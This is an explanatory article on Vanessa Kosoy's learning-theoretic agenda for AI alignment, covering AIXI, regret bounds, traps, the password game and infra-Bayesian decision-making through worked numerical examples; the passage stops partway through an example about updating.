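# The learning-theoretic agenda: can a mathematical theory of agents lead to aligned AI?

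## What is the learning-theoretic agenda?

The learning-theoretic agenda (LTA) is a research programme in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want them to pursue. Vanessa Kosoy published the first full statement of it in 2018. The programme aims to develop a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents, which are systems that have goals, learn about the world and use what they learn to make long-term plans. Kosoy hopes that such a theory would let a researcher write down an AI design, state some assumptions about the world and the people the AI serves, and prove that the design is aligned under those assumptions.

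The name comes from learning theory, the mathematics behind machine learning, which studies when an algorithm can learn from data and how much data it needs. In a December 2023 interview with Will Petillo, Kosoy said that her programme rests on the hypothesis that learning captures most of what we mean by thinking. This hypothesis may be wrong. If intelligence were a collection of unrelated tricks, each good for one kind of task, there might be no compact theory of it to find. Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, points out that evolution selected humans for gathering berries and running away from lions, yet the same brains went on to write code and design rockets. She takes this as a hint that some general guarantee of good performance underlies these abilities. It is only weak evidence, since a large stock of fairly general tricks would fit the same history.

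### Why Kosoy wants a theory

Kosoy gives three reasons, and the most important one concerns proof. A proof that an AI is aligned would leave doubt about its safety only in the proof's assumptions, which people can examine. Cryptographers already work this way. They mostly cannot prove outright that nobody will ever break a cipher, so they prove that anyone who breaks it can also solve a certain mathematical problem that seems to be hard. Users then have to trust that the problem is hard. Kosoy thinks this is much better than relying on a chain of informal steps, any of which might be wrong or hide an unstated assumption. Where a full proof is out of reach, she would settle for a precise conjecture with strong support, as cryptographers often do.

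Kosoy notes that a provably secure protocol does not help someone who uses their birthday as a password. An alignment proof would be limited in the same way, so engineers would have to check its assumptions against the actual machine and the actual people, which might require physics, cognitive science or evolutionary biology. Alignment is also harder to define than security. Cryptographers can fairly easily express "nobody can read the message without the key" in mathematics, but a good part of the agenda consists of looking for a mathematical definition of "the AI does what its user values."

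Her second reason is that data extrapolates poorly without a theory. Experiments show how a system behaves under the conditions tested, but it is hard to know whether the results carry over to new domains, larger scales or different algorithms. Kosoy expects theory and experiment together to be very powerful for this kind of extrapolation, even if the theory alone never makes a numerical prediction. She gave Petillo the example of language models that imitate humans. An AI strong enough to defend people against other, dangerous AIs would have to model the world and plan far better than humans do. That would take it far from its training data, and she thought it extremely unclear whether it would stay aligned.

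The remaining reason is that Kosoy expects a theory of agents to give people a vocabulary that helps them reason about AI. Similarly, an engineer who knows what heat, work, temperature and entropy are will reason better about engines, even without doing any calculations.

These reasons require very different amounts of theory. Proving something about a realistic AI takes a nearly complete theory, while a good concept can be useful on its own. In a review posted under the 2023 essay, Marcus Ogren, who discloses being married to Kosoy, calls the provably aligned AI a good plan but thinks the agenda is far more likely to help in smaller ways, by revealing unknown pitfalls or supplying parts that other researchers can use ad hoc.

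Kosoy studies agents, even though many AI systems are not agents, because the catastrophes she worries about come from AIs that build sophisticated models of the world and use them to plan towards the wrong goals. Her proposed defence is an AI with the same abilities and the right goals. From this she draws a rather sweeping argument for working on any basic question about agency. She argues that if an AI lacks some aspect of agency that nobody understands, it is probably too weak to protect humanity. If the AI has that aspect, nobody knows why or how, and the AI is probably unaligned, because alignment is a small target and a large unexplained factor is likely to make the designers miss.

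The argument holds only if an aligned AI must be powerful enough to protect humanity from other AIs. It also makes every open question about agency relevant but doesn't establish which to work on first. To decide that, Kosoy starts from an existing model of an ideal agent and lists its problems.

### Agents and learning in a small example

In a simple example, an agent faces a box with two buttons and a lamp. It presses one button, sees whether the lamp lights, then presses a button again. It gets one point each time the lamp lights. The presses are its actions, whether the lamp lights is its observation, and the points are its reward. A history is the record of actions and observations so far.

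An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each next observation after every history. An agent's hypothesis class is the set of environments it treats as possible. Suppose the class contains only Box L and Box R. In Box L, the left button lights the lamp 80% of the time and the right button 20% of the time. In Box R, these probabilities are swapped. If the real box is neither type (perhaps the lamp lights on every other press, whichever button the agent chooses), none of the agent's hypotheses is correct.

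A policy specifies what the agent does after every possible history. Examples are "always press left" and "press left, then switch if the lamp stays dark". Even this toy example has 32 deterministic policies, because there are five histories to plan for (the empty one and the four possible results of the first press) and two buttons to choose from after each.

To compare policies, the agent needs a prior, the probabilities it gives its hypotheses before seeing anything. Suppose it gives each box 50%. Bayesian updating changes these probabilities in proportion to how well each hypothesis predicted what happened. If the agent presses left and the lamp lights, which had an 80% chance in Box L and a 20% chance in Box R, the probability of Box L rises from 50% to 80%. Weighting the two boxes by these new probabilities, the chance that a second left press lights the lamp is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2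 = 0.68.

Utility is a score for a whole history, here the total number of points, and expected utility is the average of that score weighted by probability. The two policies do as follows:

| Policy | Expected points in Box L | Expected points in Box R | Average under the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always press left | 1.60 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Press left, switch if dark | 1.48 | 0.88 | 1.18 |

No policy has a higher average than 1.18, so the switching policy is Bayes-optimal for this prior. It does slightly worse in Box L to be able to learn.

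### AIXI

Picking a prior is easy with two boxes, but an agent that knows nothing about its world needs a more general method. The usual candidate is Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple hypotheses. Kolmogorov complexity makes "simple" precise. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A string of a million ones has low complexity because a very short program can print it. For nearly every string of a million coin flips, the shortest program is about as long as the string itself. Switching from one universal programming language to another changes all complexities by at most a fixed amount.

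The Solomonoff prior applies this to hypotheses. It covers every environment that a program can compute and gives an environment of complexity K a weight of 2^(−K), so each extra bit of program halves the weight. Suppose Box L takes a program of 100 bits, and a trick box that acts like Box L for a thousand presses and like Box R after that takes 120 bits. Box L then starts out about a million times more probable than the trick box. The two behave identically for the first thousand presses, so an agent with this prior keeps expecting Box L.

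AIXI, a model of an ideal agent that Marcus Hutter devised, puts these pieces together. It is the policy π that maximises

Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · V(π, ν)

where the sum runs over all computable environments ν, K(ν) is the complexity of ν, and V(π, ν) is the total reward that π can expect in ν (up to some time limit, or with later rewards counting for less, so that the total stays finite). This is the same calculation as the last column of the table, with every computable world in place of two boxes. Kosoy reads it as a translation of the ordinary idea of an intelligent agent: Bayesian updating stands for learning from ignorance, the Solomonoff prior for building sophisticated models, and the maximum for making plans.

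People often object to the last of these ingredients, since humans don't seem to maximise the expectation of anything. Kosoy lists expected utility as a "nonproblem". Von Neumann and Morgenstern, and later Savage, derived it from a few natural assumptions, but she puts more weight on the amount of successful theory that uses it, such as game theory and control theory. She argues that people recognise their irrationality as irrational and change their behaviour once they learn of it, which suggests that they have real preferences but act on them with limited computation or noise. She also suspects that much behavioural economics research does not replicate, though she gives no evidence. She would keep expected utility until some concrete problem requires something else.

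### Five problems with AIXI

Nobody can run AIXI, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, let alone find the best policy over all computable worlds. The obvious fix is to allow only hypotheses that run within some limit of time or memory, but the resulting agents, though computable, typically need too much computation to be practical. Researchers have efficient methods for some much smaller priors, such as those over worlds with few possible states. But these methods assume that every mistake is reversible, they usually have no form of Occam's razor, and the worlds they cover are too simple to resemble ours.

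Another gap is that AIXI is optimal only on average over its prior, while we live in one universe. In the example, the Bayes-optimal policy collects only 0.88 points in Box R, where someone who knew the box would collect 1.6. With two presses, that is just bad luck. Over many presses, we would want a frequentist guarantee, meaning that the agent eventually does well in every environment in the class. AIXI has no such guarantee, partly because a computable world can contain traps, which are irreversible changes after which the agent can no longer do well.

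AIXI's values also depend entirely on what it observes, whereas a person may care how many people suffer from malaria, including people they will never see or hear about. This is a problem for a theory of alignment, because within this framework one cannot state that an AI and its user have the same preferences. A utility function like the person's could be converted into one about observations by taking its expected value given what the agent sees, but different agents have different observations, and no natural prior covers them all.

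The fourth problem, which Kosoy calls cartesian privilege, is that AIXI applies Occam's razor to descriptions of the agent's own actions and observations. Physicists, by contrast, look for simple equations about particles or fields. If they had to write their laws in terms of the colours that fall on one person's retina, the laws would be extremely complicated. AIXI in effect treats its own point of view as a special place in the universe, and Kosoy considers the consequences pathological.

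AIXI specifies an ideal agent once someone has chosen a utility function and a programming language, but it offers no way to tell whether a real, imperfect system is an agent or what it wants. Kosoy needs a way to do this because an AI that learns human values has to treat humans as agents, and because people would like to recognise agents that arise by accident, for example inside another AI during training. Shane Legg and Hutter proposed a measure of intelligence, roughly a policy's expected reward under the Solomonoff prior. But the result can change drastically with the choice of programming language, and the reward has to be specified in advance, so the measure cannot reveal a system's own goals.

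### From the 2018 agenda to the present

AIXI and its faults influenced the agenda from the start. Kosoy told Petillo that she came across papers on general AI by Hutter and Jürgen Schmidhuber by chance and liked the mathematics. She said she became convinced that such AI was dangerous only later, when she saw that nothing in the mathematics made an AI care about humans. The 2018 agenda already proposed to express alignment guarantees as bounds on regret, the reward an agent loses compared with the best policy for the true environment.

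In 2020 Kosoy and Alex Appel, who writes under the name Diffractor, published a series of posts on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning for agents whose hypothesis class does not contain the real world. The opening post, *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, explains that the series began as a write-up of Kosoy's earlier posts on "incomplete models". The mathematics in those posts did not quite work, but Kosoy found a more general version that did, and five months later the new series replaced the old material. According to the post, nearly all the ideas and theorems were Kosoy's, and Appel wrote everything up and filled in the proofs. Kosoy had written three papers when Filan (2021) interviewed her about the series the next spring, and anyone who wanted to follow the agenda had to read long technical posts on internet forums.

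Infra-Bayesian physicalism, which followed in 2021, is an attempt to remove the agent's privileged point of view. Kosoy explained it at length to Filan (2022) in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*. In 2022 she used it to sketch an alignment protocol, PreDCA, in which an AI would identify its user, infer what the user values and act on those values. The 2023 essay restated the whole programme and renamed the protocol Physicalist Superimitation. Kosoy was then fairly optimistic that the agenda would lead to a solution, but much less sure that it would do so in time, and she was clear that most of the work remained.

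Kosoy has since posted mostly learning theory, including a master's thesis on an infra-Bayesian version of a standard learning problem and a paper on regret bounds with Appel as first author. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, a funding appeal for the research group CORAL, Kosoy still describes the goal as formal proofs that alignment protocols work under well-defined assumptions.

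### Foundations, applications and infra-Bayesianism

Kosoy divides the agenda into a foundational part, which develops a general theory of agents, and an applied part, which uses that theory to study alignment. The five problems with AIXI belong to the foundational part, and the protocol belongs to the applied part. In 2023, Kosoy had described the protocol's steps but had no rigorous model or proof for it. She gives the foundations priority and says that the protocol is not the main reason for the agenda. Even if the protocol fails, she expects the theory to help analyse other people's proposals, such as debate, in which AIs argue against each other in front of a human judge.

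She also complains that people often take the agenda and infra-Bayesianism to be the same thing. The mistake is easy to make because infra-Bayesianism has the most distinctive mathematics and a large share of the posts, and newcomers usually meet it first. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* (Gelb, 2025), which Appel and Kosoy now recommend over their own introduction, describes it as a framework that developed out of the agenda. It mainly addresses one part of the second problem, how to guarantee good performance in a world that is missing from the agent's hypothesis class, and physicalism extends it to the fourth problem. Finding priors that a real computer could handle and measuring how far a system is an agent are separate lines of work. Kosoy worries that someone who meets infra-Bayesianism without the rest of the agenda can't see what it has to do with alignment.

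## What can regret bounds promise, and where do they fail?

Learning theorists usually express frequentist guarantees, which AIXI lacks, as limits on regret. Regret compares an agent with someone who knew the true environment from the start. If V(π, μ, T) is the total reward that policy π can expect in environment μ over T steps, then

Reg(π, μ, T) = max_π′ V(π′, μ, T) − V(π, μ, T)

In the box with two buttons and a lamp, someone who knew the box would expect 1.6 points, so the policy "press left, switch if dark" has a regret of 1.6 − 1.48 = 0.12 in Box L and 1.6 − 0.88 = 0.72 in Box R. Bayesian regret is the average of these numbers, weighted by the prior ζ:

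BReg(π, T) = Σ ζ(μ) · Reg(π, μ, T)

With 50% on each box, this comes to 0.42, and no policy does better. The informed person's score doesn't depend on what the agent does, so minimising Bayesian regret is the same as maximising expected reward.

### When has an agent learned?

Two presses are too few to learn much, so let the agent press T times. It could press left n times as a test, then settle on left if the lamp lit more than half the time and on right otherwise. In Box R, each test press adds 0.6 points to the regret. The chance of settling on the wrong button is at most 0.8^n, so if n is large enough to make this less than 1/T, the risk of a wrong choice adds less than 0.6 points more. For a thousand presses, 31 test presses are enough, and the regret is at most about 19 points. For a million, 62 are enough, and the regret is at most about 38 points, while the informed person's total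 has grown from 800 to 800,000.

Total regret keeps growing here, but much more slowly than time, so the average regret per press goes to zero. If total regret grew in proportion to time, the agent would keep losing a fixed amount per press on average, however much evidence it had seen. Kosoy treats learning as average regret going to zero. In this sense, an agent has learned a fact when it behaves optimally given that fact, so it has learned which environment it is in when its average reward approaches the best achievable there.

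A hypothesis class H is learnable if there are policies π_T, one for each length of time T, such that

Reg(π_T, μ, T) / T → 0 as T → ∞, for every μ in H

The policy may depend on T, as the number of test presses did, but it can't depend on μ, because the agent doesn't know μ. (Kosoy often lets the agent live forever and weights a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, so 1/(1 − γ) plays the role of T.) A regret bound is stronger than learnability because it limits how fast regret can grow. For example, if regret is at most a constant times √T, the bound only doubles when the agent lives four times as long.

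Many classes of environments are learnable. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, an explainer by a student of the theory, proves this for bandits, environments like our boxes where each observation depends only on the latest action. Worlds with finitely many states are also learnable, even when the state is partly hidden, as long as the agent can always get from any state to any other.

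### Why Bayes-optimality is not enough

A bound on a Bayes-optimal agent's average regret also bounds its regret in each environment. If its Bayesian regret per step is ε, its regret per step in an environment μ with prior probability ζ(μ) can't exceed ε/ζ(μ), or the average would be higher than ε. So if a learnable class is countable and every hypothesis in it has nonzero prior probability, Bayes-optimal policies learn it.

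Outside learnable classes, a Bayes-optimal agent may never learn anything. Suppose the agent knows that the left button lights the lamp 70% of the time. It gives 80% probability to the right button lighting the lamp 80% of the time, and 20% to the right button breaking the lamp for good. Over a long life, pressing right is worth an average of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 points per press, compared with 0.7 for pressing left, so the agent presses left forever. If the right button is in fact harmless, the agent loses 0.1 points per press and never finds out.

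Kosoy adds, in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, that doing well on average across possible universes doesn't explain why the agents that do well in ours should be anything like Bayes-optimal. She also needs to know how fast agents learn, because an alignment protocol in which an AI learns what people value is useless if the AI would need a million years of data. A regret bound could rule this out.

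### Traps

The lamp that might break is an example of a trap, and traps can make regret bounds impossible. In Kosoy's example there are two environments and two actions, A and B. In environment 1, choosing A on the first step gives a reward of −1 on every step forever, and choosing B gives +1 forever. In environment 2, the rewards are swapped.

Any policy chooses A first with some probability p. Each wrong choice costs 2 points per step, so

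Reg in environment 1 = 2pT

Reg in environment 2 = 2(1 − p)T

These add up to 2T, so at least one is T or more. Flipping a coin (p = 1/2) gives a regret of T in both environments. No strategy avoids this, because any information the agent gets comes too late to use. This is why AIXI, whose hypotheses include both environments, has no regret bound for its class.

The usual theorems assume that the environment has no traps, but some actions are irreversible. An agent can't return to its earlier state after jumping off a cliff, or after most dealings with other people, who remember what it did to them.

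When there are traps, one could give up on regret and ask only for Bayes-optimality, which remains well defined. Kosoy raises a computational objection to this in *Computational complexity of RL with traps*. Without traps, an agent with an explicit list of small environments can get close to Bayes-optimal performance in reasonable time by posterior sampling. It draws a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities, follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while, updates on what happens and draws again. With traps, this method is dangerous. If the agent gives 1% probability to the hypothesis that jumping off a certain cliff is very good, and only jumping would change that probability, then it has about a 63% chance of jumping within 100 draws.

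Kosoy asked whether some other efficient method would work, and wrote that neither answer would surprise her much. The answer was no, because finding the Bayes-optimal policy is NP-hard even when every hypothesis is deterministic and has few states, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time unless P = NP.

The hardness depends on the number of hypotheses growing with the problem. If the hypotheses are deterministic and the agent can see the current state, it only needs to track that state and which hypotheses it hasn't ruled out. With S states and N hypotheses, there are at most S × 2^N situations to plan for. Three hypotheses give only 8 possible sets of remaining hypotheses, but 50 give more than 10^15. Even approximating the best policy is hard. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee an error below some constant times 1/N. That limit is fairly mild when N is large, and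 Kosoy lists good approximation algorithms as an open research direction.

People do avoid many traps. A reader commented on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that we usually predict them from a model of the world, then test the model in some low-risk way, like poking an unidentified object with a stick. Kosoy's "expanding safety envelope" is a similar idea. The agent begins with some actions it knows to be safe. Exploring with these may show that other actions are safe, and it can then explore with those too. The guarantee would compare the agent with the best policy that uses only actions discoverable in this way. This seems sensible, but it requires a world where safe experiments provide information about dangerous ones, and the two-environment example has no safe experiments.

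Another option is to let the agent ask for help. Kosoy proved that if the agent can hand decisions to an advisor, its regret over a lifetime T grows no faster than T^(2/3), so the bound quadruples when the lifetime is eight times longer. The proof assumed that the advisor was always more likely to take the optimal action than any other. Kosoy acknowledged that this is a strong assumption, and it does not explain how the advisor learned about the traps. She has also proposed metacognitive agents, which run programs to improve their plans before acting.

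### The password game

Suppose there are no traps at all. We might then hope that simple environments are quick to learn. Kosoy writes the natural hope as a regret bound of the form

Õ(K^α · τ^β · T^δ), with δ < 1

where the Õ hides constants and logarithms. K is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is roughly the amount of information the agent has to learn. τ is the diameter, the longest time that someone who knows the environment needs, on average, to get from one state to another. It has to be in the bound because a very large diameter is almost a trap. There was some reason for optimism, since Russo and Van Roy had shown that in bandit problems regret grows with the square root of the prior's entropy, another measure of the information to be learned.

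An example with a password refutes this hope. The agent types bits into a terminal, one per step. After n bits, the terminal either unlocks or clears the entry so the agent can try again. Once the terminal is unlocked, the agent can earn 1 point per step indefinitely. Before that, it gets no points and no hint about which bits were wrong.

Let n = 20. A program for this environment contains the rules of the game, which have a fixed length, plus 20 bits for the password. The diameter is 39 steps, because in the worst case the agent has typed one wrong bit and needs 19 more steps to clear it and 20 to type the right password. So the environment is simple, and every mistake is quick to reverse. But there are 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible passwords, and the agent can only try them one by one. On average it needs about 524,000 attempts, or over ten million steps, whereas an agent that knew the password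 would get in after 20.

To compare this with the hoped-for bound, suppose α = β = 1, δ = 1/2, the hidden constant is 1, and K includes only the password's bits. Let the agent play for 2^n steps. With a 20-bit password, it has time for about 52,000 attempts and a 5% chance of getting in, so it misses out on almost everything the informed person earns.

| Password length | Hoped-for limit on regret | Average regret after 2^n steps |
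|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 0.8 million | about 1 million |
| 40 bits | 3.3 billion | about 1.1 trillion |
| 60 bits | 7.7 trillion | about 1.1 million trillion |

With a larger constant, the bound would hold at 20 bits but still fail as more bits are added, because each extra bit doubles the actual regret and multiplies the limit by only a little more than 1.4. Other choices of α, β and δ, with δ less than 1, only change where the bound fails, because 2^n eventually outgrows any fixed power of n times 2^(δn).

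A regret bound with an extra factor of 2^K still holds in the password game, but it is close to worthless, since a decent model of the real world would surely take at least thousands of bits. Kosoy's *Entropic Regret I* proves a bound for deterministic environments without traps that uses the prior's entropy and a dimension of the hypothesis class. A 20-bit password has only 20 bits of entropy, so some other quantity in such a bound has to account for the regret from guessing.

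Counting states doesn't solve the problem either. If the agent can't see what it has typed, a machine with about 40 states can run the 20-bit game, since it only has to track how many bits the agent has entered and whether they were all correct. Kosoy notes that Ronca and De Giacomo, who studied learning in environments of this type, assumed that random actions have a good chance of reaching every state. That assumption excludes the game, because a random attempt at a 20-bit password succeeds about once in a million tries.

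### Separating structure from luck

Kosoy proposes to stop penalizing the agent for not knowing the password. The same game has two descriptions. The first has 2^20 equally likely hypotheses, each with its own fixed password. The second has a single hypothesis, in which 20 coin flips set the password before play begins. Any given policy leads to the same observations with the same probabilities under both, so the Bayes-optimal policy is also the same. But its Bayesian regret is huge under the first description and zero under the second, because the best policy for the single hypothesis is chosen without knowing how the coins landed.

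Bayesian regret therefore depends on which uncertainty counts as ignorance about the environment (epistemic uncertainty) and which counts as chance within it (aleatoric uncertainty). One could cheat by putting all of the agent's uncertainty into a single random environment, where the Bayes-optimal policy would have zero regret without learning anything. Even the two environments with opposite traps would cause no regret if they were merged into one where a coin flip decided which action was the bad one.

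To draw the line in a principled way, Kosoy borrows a measure called sophistication from algorithmic statistics. Take an object x and split its description into a program p and an input y, so that running p on y outputs x. The split has to be nearly as short as the shortest description of x:

|p| + |y| ≤ K(x) + c

for some small allowance c. The c-sophistication of x is the length of the shortest p that works. It measures how much of the information in x is structure, and the rest counts as random. The program p must also halt on every input. Without this condition, p could be a general-purpose interpreter and y the real program, and nothing would count as structure. For the password game, p contains the rules and y is the password.

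An epistemic regret bound would then look like this, with P for the sophistication of the environment:

Õ(P^α · 2^(η(K + c − P)) · τ^β · T^δ)

The agent's regret may grow exponentially with the random part of the environment, but only polynomially with the structured part. If a world's rules take 500 bits to specify and its password takes 20, the exponential factor is about 2^(20η) instead of 2^(520η).

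In 2023 Kosoy hoped this was true but hadn't proved it, and she was unsure how to choose c (she suggested the logarithm of K). The formula also looks too pessimistic for many ordinary worlds. A city's street plan contains a lot of detail that no short rule would generate, but a newcomer can learn it by walking around, without guessing. Her more general version, which she also hasn't proved, might handle this better. It would bound the average regret over a family of environments, using the family's complexity and dimension, so individual details wouldn't all have to count as passwords.

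### When the true world is not in the hypothesis class

The discussion so far has assumed that the true environment is one of the agent's hypotheses. When it isn't, learning theorists call the problem nonrealizable, and this is the normal case for a real agent. To plan with a hypothesis, the agent has to be able to compute roughly what would happen if it were true, so its hypotheses must be simpler than the agent. But the world contains the agent, along with people and other computers, and is far more complex than any of them. AIXI has a similar problem. It considers only computable worlds, and AIXI is uncomputable, so it has no hypothesis for a world that contains another AIXI.

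A regret bound guarantees nothing about environments outside the class, where performance can be as bad as possible. An example in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* carries over to our box. Suppose that pressing left loses a point, pressing right loses nothing and the lamp doesn't affect the score. The agent's hypotheses are all bandits, in which each button lights the lamp with some fixed probability. One policy is to press left as long as the lamp goes on, off, on, off, and to press right forever once the pattern breaks. In any bandit, the pattern soon breaks, so the policy's expected regret over its whole life is at most about 2.2 points, which is excellent. But if the real lamp always alternates this way, the policy loses a point on every press forever.

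Adding alternating lamps to the class leaves the same problem for other sequences. In the post's next example, a lamp lights exactly when the press number isn't divisible by a square greater than 1. No finite-state hypothesis predicts this sequence, so a policy can fail on it with almost no increase in its regret within the class.

The example shows that low regret within the class doesn't provide the provable guarantee Kosoy wants, though the post grants that it feels contrived, and it's fair to object that no sensible training process would produce such a policy. Bayes-optimal agents avoid this mistake if they know that their actions don't affect what they observe. Without that knowledge, they can make a stranger one. In another of the post's examples, the observations happen to spell out a promise in Morse code that the agent will receive a long run of rewards if it keeps taking an action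 that reduces its reward until a certain time. The promise is false, and a new one follows. Under some priors, the agent repeatedly complies for a sizeable part of its life, even though none of its hypotheses contains a trap.

A prior based on simplicity may offer some protection. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane proved in 2011 that a version of Solomonoff's method can learn to predict the regular part of a sequence, such as every second bit, even when the rest follows no computable rule. Their result covers prediction, where the agent's choices don't change what happens next. Kosoy lists extending it to agents that act as an open problem.

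For tasks such as classifying images, theorists have a well-developed answer to nonrealizability. They compare the learner with the best hypothesis in its class instead of with the truth. The corresponding bound for an agent would be

Reg(T) = o(T) + d · T

where o(T) is a part that grows more slowly than time, and d is the distance from the true environment to the closest hypothesis. There are some results of this kind for agents, but far fewer than for classification. They also allow the agent to go on losing up to d per step forever, so they are only reassuring if one of its hypotheses is nearly right.

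It is hard to form a nearly right hypothesis about an environment that contains other agents. If Alice and Bob each predict the other by simulation, Alice has to simulate Bob simulating Alice, and so on without end. More computing power doesn't fix this. Suppose Alice and Bob each choose heads or tails, and Alice wants the choices to match while Bob wants them to differ. If both could predict the other's definite choice and act on the prediction, the choices would have to both match and differ. The grain of truth problem is to find a class of hypotheses that is broad enough to be useful and still contains the other agents that use it to learn.

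Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proposed a solution that uses reflective oracles. An oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions no ordinary program can answer. A reflective oracle gives consistent answers about programs that may themselves consult it, which lets agents reason about each other without an infinite regress. Kosoy objects that there are many reflective oracles, and the solution works only if all the agents use the same one. In effect, somebody has to design the agents to be compatible. That might be possible for AIs from one developer, but not for an AI and its human user, or for AIs from rival companies. Infra-Bayesianism, the answer to nonrealizability that Kosoy presented to Filan, instead lets the agent use hypotheses that leave part of the world unspecified.

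## How does infra-Bayesianism handle a world the agent cannot model?

Suppose an agent watches an endless string of bits. Every even-numbered bit is 0, and the odd-numbered bits come from a process too complicated for the agent to compute. A Bayesian agent's hypotheses must assign a probability to every bit, so it has to guess at the odd ones, and all its guesses may be wrong. An infra-Bayesian agent can adopt the hypothesis "every even-numbered bit is 0" and predict nothing about the rest.

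Kosoy used an example like this in 2021 on AXRP, Filan's podcast. She called Bayesian agents dogmatic, because they are in effect certain that the world is easy to compute. An infra-Bayesian agent can believe that some aspects of the world are simple without believing that all of them are.

The hypothesis about even bits is the set of all probability distributions under which those bits are certain to be 0. This is a credal set, meaning it is closed (it includes its limit points) and convex (it includes every mixture of its members). The agent assigns no probabilities to the members of the set. Averaging the members would give a single distribution, which would again assign probabilities to the odd bits. Economists call this kind of ignorance Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished it from risk with known odds.

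### A bet on an unfamiliar coin

An agent that doesn't average over the possibilities needs another way to choose. Suppose all it knows about a coin is that the chance of heads, p, lies between 0.4 and 0.7. Someone offers it a $1 bet at even odds on either side. Betting on heads is worth 2p − 1 dollars on average, and betting on tails is worth 1 − 2p.

A Bayesian needs a prior over p. One who considers every value in the range equally likely ends up with a 55% chance of heads and bets on it. An infra-Bayesian uses the maximin rule, which selects the option whose worst-case expected value is highest:

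max_a min_{P ∈ C} E_P[U(a)]

Here a is the option, C is the credal set and U is the payoff.

| Choice | Value if p = 0.4 | Value if p = 0.7 | Worst case | Bayesian's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on heads | −$0.20 | +$0.40 | −$0.20 | +$0.10 |
| Bet on tails | +$0.20 | −$0.40 | −$0.40 | −$0.10 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The infra-Bayesian refuses the bet, but it would accept better odds. If a correct bet on heads paid $1.60, the bet's worst-case value would be 0.4 × 1.60 − 0.6 × 1 = +$0.04. The agent takes the minimum over the possible chances of heads, not over the ways the coin can land, so it doesn't assume that it will lose every bet.

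Kosoy and Appel use the name Murphy for the imagined adversary who picks the worst member of the set. Murphy is only a name for the "min" in the formula. Appel warns newcomers against treating Murphy as a real opponent with his own plans, because this leads them to mix up very different hypotheses.

The infra-Bayesian's prices for two separate tickets also may not add up to its price for the pair. It would pay up to 40 cents for a ticket that pays $1 on heads and up to 30 cents for one that pays $1 on tails, but up to $1 for both together, because one of them is sure to win. The Bayesian's prices for the two tickets are 55 and 45 cents, which do add up to $1.

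With an ordinary coin, it's hard to see what the infra-Bayesian gains by refusing the bet, since most of the range favours heads. Caution makes more sense when someone else knows more than the agent.

### The Dutch-booking Bayesians

Brittany Gelb describes such a case in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025). There are two yes-no questions, and all four combinations of answers are equally likely. A powerful predictor called Omega chooses which one to ask Bob, a Bayesian. Bob can bet on "yes" or "no", or refuse to bet. He wins $1.10 if he is right and loses $1 if he is wrong.

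Bob has a probability distribution over the answers and over which question Omega will ask. Whatever question he hears, he must assign a probability of 50% or more to at least one of "yes" and "no". He therefore expects to gain at least 0.5 × $1.10 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.05 by betting on that answer, and he bets.

But Omega knows the true answers and can predict how Bob would respond to either question. Bob's two responses are both right only a quarter of the time. In all other cases, Omega asks a question that he will get wrong. Bob's real average is

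0.25 × $1.10 − 0.75 × $1 = −$0.475

A Dutch book is a set of bets that each look acceptable but together guarantee a loss. Bob can still win a single round, so here the loss only becomes practically certain over many rounds. Gelb attributes this to Bob's assumption that his choice of answer doesn't affect which answer is correct. To avoid the loss, Bob would have to give up this harmless-sounding assumption and believe in a rather strange causal structure.

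Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, also considers the four combinations equally likely, but her credal set allows every rule by which Omega might pick the question. Suppose she plans to answer "yes" whichever question Omega asks. Under one rule, Omega asks a question whose answer is "no" whenever there is one, which makes her plan worth −$0.475. Each of her other betting plans has a similar worst case. Refusing is worth $0 under every rule, so Ingrid refuses.

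Bob has other ways to stop losing. If he could answer by flipping a coin that Omega couldn't foresee, he would be right half the time and earn 5 cents a round on average. Kosoy and Appel deliberately exclude this option by treating any source of random numbers as part of the environment, where a predictor might be able to read it. Bob might also notice his losses and stop betting if one of his hypotheses were "I usually lose when I bet". That hypothesis is not hard to state, so the example doesn't prove that every Bayesian would keep losing. Ingrid's advantage is that she is safe from the first round and never has to guess how Omega works.

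Her caution has a price. If Omega picked the questions by flipping a coin, Ingrid would miss out on 5 cents a round.

### Why updating is difficult

So far, the agent has made a single decision. An agent that learns also has to revise its beliefs. If it does this by applying Bayes' rule separately to every distribution in the credal set, it can abandon a good plan halfway through.

Consider a slightly altered version of a game that Appel and Kosoy use. Someone flips a fair coin and shows it to the agent, who then says "heads" or "tails". The agent doesn't know which of two sets of rules applies:

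| Coin and response | Reward under Copy | Reward under Reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Coin shows tails, agent says "tails" | 1 | 0.5 |
| Coin shows tails, agent says "heads" | 0 | 0.5 |
| Coin shows heads, agent says "tails" | 0 | 1 |
| Coin shows heads, agent says "heads" | 1 | 0.1 |

When the coin shows tails, saying "tails" is at least as good as saying "heads" under both sets of rules, so the agent only has to choose its response to heads. Before the flip, it can compare two plans. Always saying "tails" is worth 0.5 under Copy and 0.75 under Reverse, so its worst case is 0.5. Matching the coin is worth 1 under Copy and 0.3 under Reverse, so its worst case is 0.3. The agent should therefore plan to say "tails" whatever the coin shows.

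Now the coin shows heads. Both sets of rules gave this a 50% chance, so Bayes' rule favours neither. An agent that looks only at what can still happen says "heads", because that earns at least 0.1 and "tails" might earn 0. Its policy as a whole is then the one with the worst case of 0.3.

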